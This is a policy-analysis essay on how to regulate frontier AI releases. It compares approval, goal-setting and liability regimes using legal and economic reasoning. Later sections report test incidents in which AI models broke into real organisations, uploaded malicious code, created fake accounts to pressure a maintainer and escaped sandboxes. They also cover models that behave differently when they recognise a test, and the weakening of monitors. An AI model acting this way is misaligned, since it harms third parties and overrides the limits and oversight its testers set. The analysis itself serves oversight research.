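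The SAFE AI Act's main problem is its late start. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, federal standards would first apply in the second half of 2028, when developers might be several generations of models ahead. The sponsors promise due process, but their November announcement does not explain how an appeal would work.

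### One model under three proposals

Suppose a developer's new model takes control of a simulated electricity company's network in three out of ten attempts. The simulation has no security staff watching for intruders, so evaluators disagree about what the model could do to a real company. Their estimates range from 0.5 to 10 per cent for the chance that it will contribute to an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage within a year.

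Under the MONITOR Act, the developer has to wait to release the model. The regulator can ask for a more realistic test, and the developer has a strong reason to pay for it quickly. If the model turns out to be harmless, customers will have lost weeks or months of use, and so will the security teams that would have used it to find flaws in their own systems.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer can publish its report and release the model the same day. The verifier, which has had access throughout, must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it decides there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A verifier that believed the 10 per cent figure could therefore reasonably refer the model even if no attack was about to happen, but one that believed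 the 0.5 per cent figure probably wouldn't.

The developer might reply, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that other models offer the same help. The July bill is unclear on this. It covers only help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer. But its exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model.

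Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably stay on sale. Officials would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the developer's lawyers would point out that the experts' estimates differed by a factor of 20.

Given the same uncertainty, the MONITOR Act would therefore keep the model off the market, Anthropic's draft would keep it on the market, and FRONTIER's result would depend on one verifier's judgement. Gottheimer's bill would delay the model by up to 60 days and then allow it. The SAFE AI Act's result would depend on the cyber standard officials had written. If the developer planned to publish the weights, Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER would help only if someone raised the alarm before publication.

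### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with how fast models improve. Under the bill, CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

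Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on 30 November. His outline would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would give independent evaluators inside companies "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

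The new outline goes much further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws, while the outline would let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the federal ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. It has also delayed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which is the collective action problem Schiff described.

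OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is a goal-setting scheme, and it needs a measure of ability, for which perplexity is one candidate.

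Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If it gave the actual words probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. If limits were based on perplexity, a developer would need to show stronger safeguards before its models' perplexity fell below an agreed level.

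The measure is inexpensive to run, and an outside team could repeat it in an afternoon on text the developer had never seen. Scores also tend to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more data, so regulators could see when developers were approaching a limit.

But developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer near the limit could therefore build a more dangerous model with the same perplexity.

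Banks responded to risk weights in much the same way, so perplexity should not be the only threshold. It could still be a backstop alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but it would be a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted the next word better than people did.

Some lawmakers want a fixed limit instead of one that rises. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and make developers suspend advanced work until a new federal department sets safety requirements. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or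 could threaten humanity. Regulators would find it hard to tell when a model met that definition.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and would require federal approval of high-risk systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company." Requiring a vote of Congress would also expose each charter to political bargaining unrelated to safety.

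### Whether a licence would be a prior restraint

A law requiring approval before release could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which officials stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

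Opponents of licensing can argue that a model is a means of producing and receiving speech. They can compare licensing models to the English system of licensing printers, the classic prior restraint, which also controlled the use of a machine. They can also cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring him to get an export licence was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The ruling is a weak precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules before a final decision.

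Supporters can reply that the government would be regulating what a model does rather than speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network looks like the same kind of regulation. Model weights are also harder to call speech than source code, since people can read source code but not billions of numbers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

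Whether an American regulator would win in court may depend on what it tests for. It would almost certainly lose if it used China's list of risks, which includes offences against "socialist core values", but would have a much better chance if it tested only for a short list of dangerous abilities. Biological weapons are a harder case than hacking, because the danger lies in information that the model gives to a person. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

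Even if a licence is a prior restraint, it may be lawful with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time, and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to ban a film. It also required courts to rule promptly. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this model, because officials could not block a release without a judge. The July version of FRONTIER put the burden of proof on the government and allowed an appeal, but an order could take effect before the appeal. The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a challenge, particularly if it let the regulator delay a decision indefinitely.

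In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* procedure is unnecessary if a permit system is unrelated to the content of speech. A court that saw capability tests as purely functional could therefore uphold a law with fewer safeguards for speech. Relying on that ruling would be risky for Congress, because developers that want to publish their weights have the strongest claim to be speaking, and weight releases are the ones officials most need to stop in advance.

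## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases differ in who decides, who takes the measurements, and how many decisions are made. The yearly counts below are rough. The Chinese figure is extrapolated from the national register's growth between January and October 2026, and the figures for the older regimes are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Case | Who decides | What they measure | Who measures | Can anyone undo the harm? | Decisions a year | How the regime failed |
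|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review and suspension, 2026 | Developers in law, officials in practice | Hacking ability and safeguards | Government testers, by unpublished methods | No, but developers can switch off hosted models | 25 to 40, if officials review every frontier release | Stopped a model over an ability that weaker models shared |
| China's filing system | The internet regulator | Answers to risk questions, training data | The developer, then local officials | Partly, by removing the service | About 600 | Most inspected companies had data problems; no test of catastrophic abilities |
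| Drugs | The FDA | Safety and benefit in trials | The company; the FDA reanalyses its data | No, but sales can stop | Dozens of new drugs | Approved Vioxx; delayed useful drugs |
| Aircraft | The FAA, largely through company staff | Compliance with design rules | The manufacturer | No, but the fleet can stop flying | A few new designs | Certified the 737 MAX |
| Armed forces | Civilians for the gravest decisions, officers for the rest | Military results, civilian deaths | Mostly the military | No | From none to many thousands | Killed hostages under strict rules; reported less under loose ones |
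| Offshore oil | The company, once the regulator accepts its safety case | Chance and scale of major accidents | The company and a verifier it chooses | No | A few new platforms, more wells | Poor maintenance and gas leaks despite accepted cases |
| Banks | The bank, within capital rules | Chance that borrowers default | The bank, using an approved model | Partly, with capital or public money | Hundreds of models to check | Banks underestimated risk where that saved them capital |
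| AI laws in force | The developer | Mostly the developer's own thresholds | The developer; the EU can also test | As for the US | No approvals, only reports | Left doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the July hack |
| Proposals of late 2026 | The developer, a regulator or a judge | Catastrophic risk | Private or government evaluators | As for the US | 25 to 40, if they cover every frontier release | Untried |

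In nearly every row, the party that wants to go ahead produces most of the evidence. This explains the failures better than the choice between approval and goals does. A new American airliner needs a certificate, while a German bank can make a loan without prior approval, but Boeing and the banks went wrong in a similar way. Each estimated the risk itself, gained from a low estimate, and had information that the authority did not see. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, particularly since disasters are better documented than the accidents a regime prevents.

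### Shavell's four conditions

Instead of regulating a risky activity in advance, a government can let victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that decide which works better. Liability works better if firms know more about their risks than the authority does, because each firm can then choose its own precautions. Regulation works better if a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if it might escape a lawsuit. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts deal only with the firms that cause harm, while a regulator deals with every firm. Shavell thought governments had broadly followed this logic by leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating health and environmental hazards directly.

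Liability is the purest form of goal-setting because the state imposes no duty except to pay for the damage. But regulating in advance can mean setting fixed duties as well as requiring approval, so showing that lawsuits are inadequate doesn't by itself justify approving each release.

Developers know more than officials about how they built a model. They know much less about what it will do, and outside testers can sometimes match them on that question. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50. AISI's forecast was badly wrong, but its test measured the model's ability without depending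 on OpenAI. The first condition therefore supports leaving the design of safeguards to developers more than it supports letting them judge alone whether the resulting model is dangerous.

A developer is also likely to escape some suits. Victims can't sue over intrusions they don't know about, and *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches when Anthropic found them in July. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, warned AI companies that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, but a victim must know about the attack to file one. Even a victim who finds an attack may struggle to show which model helped the attacker, especially if several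 could have done so.

Administrative cost matters less for frontier AI than for most industries. A few large companies make all the releases, and even an expensive review would cost little compared with training the model. The delay to useful products matters more.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the conditions interact. Suppose that 2 per cent of releases would each cause $100 billion of harm. Reviewing a model delays it, at a cost of $0.2 billion. Reviewers also wrongly block 5 per cent of the safe models, each worth $2 billion. Review is worthwhile if

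*p* × *q* × *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *V*

Here *p* is the share of releases that are dangerous, *q* the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch, and *H* the harm from one of them. *D* is the cost of delay, *b* the share of safe models that reviewers block, and *V* the value of a safe model. With the figures above, this becomes

2% × *q* × $100 billion > $0.2 billion + 98% × 5% × $2 billion

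The right-hand side comes to $0.298 billion, so the benefits of review exceed its cost if it catches more than about 15 per cent of the dangerous models. Two-thirds of that cost comes from delay and one-third from wrongly blocked models, so under these assumptions a faster review would help more than a more lenient one.

The required catch rate of 15 per cent depends heavily on the share of releases that are dangerous and the harm each one does. If only 0.2 per cent of releases were dangerous, or if each dangerous release did $10 billion of harm, even a review that caught every dangerous model would cost more than it saved. If a foreign developer would soon release a similar model and cause half the harm anyway, the review would have to catch about 30 per cent of dangerous models.

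The record so far also cannot establish what *p* is. If 2 per cent of releases were dangerous, there would still be a 71 per cent chance that 17 releases in a row caused no disaster.

The catch rate is uncertain too. It is probably high for hacking, since testers can watch a model break into a network, but it may be much lower for a model that hides its aims. In April Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected it if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued goals of its own. Redwood Research published a response whose author agreed that the model probably had no hidden aims of this kind, but found the evidence for the assessment's reliability weak in several places.

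Now suppose the government relies on liability instead. The developer is worth $50 billion, and there is a 60 per cent chance that a court holds it responsible for the $100 billion of harm. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is

60% × $50 billion = $30 billion

The developer faces only 30 per cent of the harm. If a $1 billion safeguard would remove a 2 per cent chance of this disaster, it would save society $2 billion on average but the developer only $0.6 billion, so the developer has a financial reason to leave it out. Investors value the largest developers at far more than $50 billion, but much of that value could disappear after a disaster, before any victim could collect damages.

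Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had often treated escaping court and being unable to pay as one problem. The example shows why the two problems need different remedies. Awarding extra damages to make up for the 40 per cent chance of escape would not work here, because the developer has no more money to take. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets, both of which Shavell analysed in later work, would deal with the inability to pay. If insurance covered the missing $50 billion, the developer and its insurer would together face 60 per cent of the harm. Better logs and compulsory incident reports would deal with escape. If they raised the chance of being caught to 90 per cent, the share of the harm faced would be 45 per cent without insurance and 90 per cent with it.

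An insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the developer and to charge less if the developer had good safeguards. But it would face the same lack of evidence as a regulator, and probably few insurers would offer $50 billion of cover for a risk with no history of claims.

### Models that change within weeks

Every older regime in the table regulates something that stays unchanged long enough for an authority to study it. By contrast, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later, and a model in training can change from week to week.

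This weakens approval more than goal-setting, because the authority may approve one version while customers use another. Outside testing already has this problem. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. In that case, at least, the difference made the testing more cautious.

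Fast change also weakens fixed thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's five-month test, but two later OpenAI models solved it within months. If a law used such a test as its threshold, every new model would soon cross it. Developers can update their own thresholds faster, but then they also decide what counts as crossing one. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each model and then simply decides, without stating beforehand what result would trigger the next threshold. He thinks most of its decisions have been good, but a regulator would struggle to enforce a developer's framework if its thresholds were that vague.

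### The intrusions of 2026

Most approval regimes are designed for products that do their damage after release. But in 2026, several models attacked real organisations while people were still testing them. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three more cases. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a connection open by mistake.

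According to Hamit, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real but carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's security staff or software removed it about an hour later. A research model that Anthropic never intended to release scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was unconnected to the exercise.

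Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to stop, but a fault in the test kept it going, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The model then broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the case in August, widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

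No customer could use the January version of Opus 4.6 or the research model, so an authority that acts only on release would have had no say over either. This is a problem for the proposal in Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, which would let regulators pause a dangerous deployment. The article presents it as an advantage that regulators would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available. Liability was no more effective, because most of the victims did not know what had happened, and even the company took about seven months to discover the January case.

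Government testers can cause the same kind of harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI ran 122 hacking tests on seven models between 25 and 28 July and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to mirror what an attacker would have, and had switched off the model developers' usual filters.

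An approval regime would require many more tests like these, so it could add to the danger unless the government first secured its own test sites. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said after the incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. Rules on isolating models, monitoring them and reporting escapes should therefore bind everyone who runs such tests, including contractors and government testers, and such rules fit a goal-setting regime.

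### Weights that nobody can recall

The main weakness of goal-setting is that it depends on correcting mistakes after they happen, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. An authority that approves each release can prevent the mistake, but only within its jurisdiction.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks that this limit defeats most attempts to restrain development. He argues that training leaves no physical trace like those of a nuclear programme, that methods and chips are widely available, and that a country which held back its own developers would mainly help its rivals. Just Security disagrees about chips, arguing that governments can control their supply because only a few companies make them. Both may be right about different models. Koonin's example of a training run that nobody could distinguish from weather forecasting is a model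 with 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A frontier run needs far more equipment and is harder to hide, but smaller models usually achieve the same results later. Approval can therefore delay the public release of dangerous weights, and defenders need to use that time.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike drugs, frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may not predict their behavior afterwards. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that in 43 per cent of audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which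 direction.

The missing estimate makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated test environment) and set tasks that most of them could solve only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Better training may have caused the improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models behaved better in other tests because of training or because they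 recognised the evaluation.

Test recognition is the biggest problem for a regime that approves a model based on a few weeks of tests. It affects capability tests less, because a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose but can't break into a network without having the skill to do it. A high score therefore remains good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score becomes weaker evidence that it doesn't. An authority could reasonably refuse a model that shows a dangerous ability, but it should be much slower to treat good behavior in a test as proof of safety.

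Goal-setting would avoid this problem if officials could watch how a model behaves in real use, but that is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested frontier models for AISI before release and found that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as more important now because developers cannot guarantee that agents will behave as intended. A developer that found nothing wrong in its logs would therefore have weaker evidence of safety than a year earlier.

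### The caseload and the shortage of evaluators

The number of decisions an approval regime would face depends on where the law sets its threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that in April 2025 about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 training operations, the EU's threshold, and two had used more than 10^26, the American states' threshold. They forecast the number of models by the end of 2028 by projecting total computing power and dividing it among models of different sizes.

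| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range | Average added each year, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 | About 37 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 | About 22 |

The number would grow faster in later years. A threshold that moved with the frontier, covering any model within a tenth of the largest training run, would cover only 14 to 16 models a year. Kumar and Manning warn that their data may miss smaller models. They also warn that a law may not apply to a model sold only abroad but might apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

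The releases of 2026 suggest that the lowest of these estimates is too low for a regulator's purposes. By mid-November Anthropic had released at least ten models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. OpenAI had released at least seven, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra. Together they released at least 17, or about one every two and a half weeks. Some were updates that shared most of their training with an earlier model, and some were probably smaller than frontier models, so the forecast may still be right about training runs. But customers receive each version as a separate release, and an authority would have to decide whether it needed a new approval. Adding Google, Meta, SpaceX and the leading Chinese developers brings the total to perhaps 25 to 40 releases a year.

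With 30 releases a year and 30 days for each review, an authority would have two or three reviews open on average. China's regulator handles many times more reviews, though its test is much easier. Releases also come in clusters, as on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them.

The harder constraint is the number of people who can do the tests. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations after the July incident and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An authority with no other testers would have had to stop approving the most capable models, or approve them without those tests. Three outside organisations, including AISI, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. All four of Anthropic's intrusions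 happened in tests built by a single partner.

National rivalry makes the shortage worse. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report that the White House then asked both companies not to share their September models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Consecutive 30-day reviews by two governments would take up most of the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and its successor.

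A shortage of evaluators weakens approval most because developers can't release a model until evaluators have reviewed it. The shortage also weakens any goal-setting regime that relies on independent audits, but an audit can wait a month without keeping a product off the market.

### How the two approaches can work together

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), found that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount. A regulator doesn't know enough about each firm to set the right standard for it, and liability fails when firms escape suit or can't pay. Using both is generally better, and the older regimes mostly do this already. For example, a British oil company must meet goals, have its safety case accepted and give notice of each well, and it remains liable for accidents.

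Regulation of frontier AI could start by letting developers decide on most releases and on nearly everything inside the company, such as training methods and responses to new jailbreaks. In return, developers would have duties from the start of training, including isolating tests and reporting escapes, and would carry insurance or keep enough assets to pay for a serious accident.

The authority would reserve a few decisions for itself. These should include whether a developer may publish the weights of a highly capable model, because no later order can correct a mistake. They should also include the first general release of a model with a new dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. Later versions would need new approval only if they went materially beyond what the authority had tested.

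Review is much easier to justify when the authority reserves it for selected releases. In the illustrative example, suppose the authority reviews one release in five and that group includes all the dangerous models. One in ten of the reviewed models is then dangerous, and review is worthwhile if it catches at least 3 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent when every release is reviewed. If the group includes only half the dangerous models, review must catch about 6 per cent of those in the group, and it can stop at most half of all dangerous models.

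The approach therefore depends on how the authority selects the models. If a developer's own test score decides whether its model needs approval, the developer has the same reason to report a low score as a bank has to report a low chance of default. Publishing the weights is a better trigger because it is easy to observe. For hosted models, the authority could combine outside capability tests with a computing threshold, and pick a few ordinary releases at random for full review. With six reserved decisions and three random ones a year, the authority would rarely have more than two reviews under way at once. The random reviews would also give it some idea of how many dangerous models the selection was missing.

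Each decision needs a deadline, but what happens when the authority misses it should depend on the kind of release. A developer can switch off a hosted model after release, so the release could go ahead if the authority had not objected within, say, 30 days. Publishing weights can't be undone, so it should require explicit approval, with a quick appeal to a court so that officials could not block a release indefinitely by doing nothing. The drawback is that this would treat open developers more harshly than closed ones, even though open models let outside researchers study AI and keep customers from depending on a few companies. Applying the rule only to models with the most dangerous abilities would reduce this harm but not remove it.

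An emergency stop would let officials intervene when developers' own decisions were wrong. To avoid a repeat of June's suspension, officials would have to give written reasons and compare the model with others already available, and the order would lapse unless a court or a fuller finding supported it. The power should apply to models in internal use and testing, where the 2026 intrusions took place.

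British officials once feared that licensing chemical plants would shift responsibility from the company to the state, and government approval of each AI release carries the same risk. A developer whose model had passed review might tell a court that the government had declared it safe. The law could address this by treating approval only as permission to release the model, so that the developer would still be liable for any harm. The developer would then also have a reason to tell reviewers what it knew, because it would have to pay for harm from any danger they missed.
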